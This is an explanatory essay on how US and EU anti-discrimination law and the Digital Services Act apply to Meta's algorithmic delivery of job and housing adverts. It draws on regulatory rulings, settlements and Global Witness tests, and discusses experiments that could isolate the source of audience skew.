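Title VII may not apply to a platform at all, since it mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions. The group Real Women in Trucking brought a charge against Meta before the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, using Meta's own data about real job adverts to allege that the delivery algorithm steers them by gender and age. Data on who received the adverts may be enough to establish a disparity, but it doesn't isolate the source. Federal enforcement has also become less likely, because an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't repeal Title VII, so private claimants can still sue.

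The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that a housing claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant can point to a policy that caused the disparity. That requirement resembles the second premise of the argument about the platform's contribution. Measuring how delivery responds to a new headline wouldn't satisfy it if the claimant objects to a gap that exists under every headline. Comparing the existing delivery rule with another one would be more useful.

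The US Justice Department alleged in a 2022 complaint that Meta's delivery system used protected traits to decide who saw housing adverts. Its settlement with Meta avoided the problem of attribution by setting targets for the difference between an advert's eligible and actual audiences. The targets, set in January 2023, gave Meta until the end of that year to keep the difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered adverts by sex and 81% by race or ethnicity. Court oversight was due to run until June 27, 2026.

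A reviewer can check compliance just by comparing the eligible audience with the actual one. Meta had to reduce the gap between them whether it came from Meta's predictions, rivals' bids or the advert's picture. Decomposing the gap might help Meta's engineers decide what to adjust, but it couldn't show whether Meta had met the target.

### European rulings on job adverts

Two European equality bodies have found that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminates indirectly. Both relied on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to run real job adverts on Facebook without targeting them by gender. When Global Witness asked British regulators to investigate, it reported that men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. A lawyer for the Dutch complainants, interviewed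 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), said that the adverts came from the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording.

MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025, in a case that the Clara Wichmann Foundation brought with Global Witness. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* explains that the institute classed showing job adverts as a service under equal treatment law. The institute accepted that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination. According to the CNN journalist Dotto, it found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm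 to stop it from reinforcing stereotypes.

France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender" (translation from HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta told Reuters that it rejected the ruling. Neither body's ruling is binding in the way a court judgment is.

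Under European law, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The claimants therefore didn't need to separate Facebook's predictions from users' reactions. If 96% of the people who see an advert for mechanics are men, women are at a disadvantage whichever of the two caused it, because Facebook decides how to use those reactions.

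A decomposition could matter at the next step, when Meta tries to justify the practice. If Meta argued that it was only following what men and women click on, an experiment with invisible pictures could test whether the skew begins before anyone has clicked. But even if the skew came entirely from clicks, Meta would still have to show that following them was necessary.

The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services does distinguish content from other parts of a service, because it excludes "the content of media and advertising". If a company refused to show loan adverts to women, a claimant could argue that the complaint was about access to a service, not the content of the adverts. An extra experimental arm in which everyone saw the same words would support that argument, although a court would still have to decide how far the exclusion goes.

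### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms before anyone proves that a particular person suffered discrimination. Article 34 requires very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. These include risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. The assessment must consider recommender systems and the systems that select and present adverts. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce these risks through reasonable measures, which may include testing and adapting their algorithms.

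Since the duty covers both how a platform works and how people use it, a platform can't avoid the duty by showing that users caused most of a gap. But knowing the source of the gap would help it choose a remedy. The platform could change the classifier if the gap comes from automatic classification of pictures, but it would need to change the auction or the budgets if the gap comes from the price of reaching women. The natural indirect effect wouldn't distinguish between these two sources, so the platform would need experiments that change one component at a time.

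Regulators can demand more than an outside auditor can. Under Article 40, they can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks. With the right data, these researchers could compare actual audiences with eligible ones, but the article doesn't let them require the platform to run a new experiment. Article 26 bans adverts that rely on profiling with sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions. To check this, a regulator needs to know which data the system uses, and can't work that out from the size of an effect on the audience. Sex isn't on the list of sensitive data, so the ban wouldn't cover most of the job adverts that Global Witness tested.

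The Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Meta has a chronological feed, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the feed isn't prominent and the app switches back to the profiled one after the user closes the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. About a year later the regulator opened a formal investigation, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*.

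The investigation doesn't depend on how much either feed affects anyone, because users have a right to the alternative. But a platform that offers both feeds could randomly assign willing users to either feed. This would change the ranking rule but not the supply of posts, at least at first. Comparing the two groups would therefore measure an effect of the platform's own choice.
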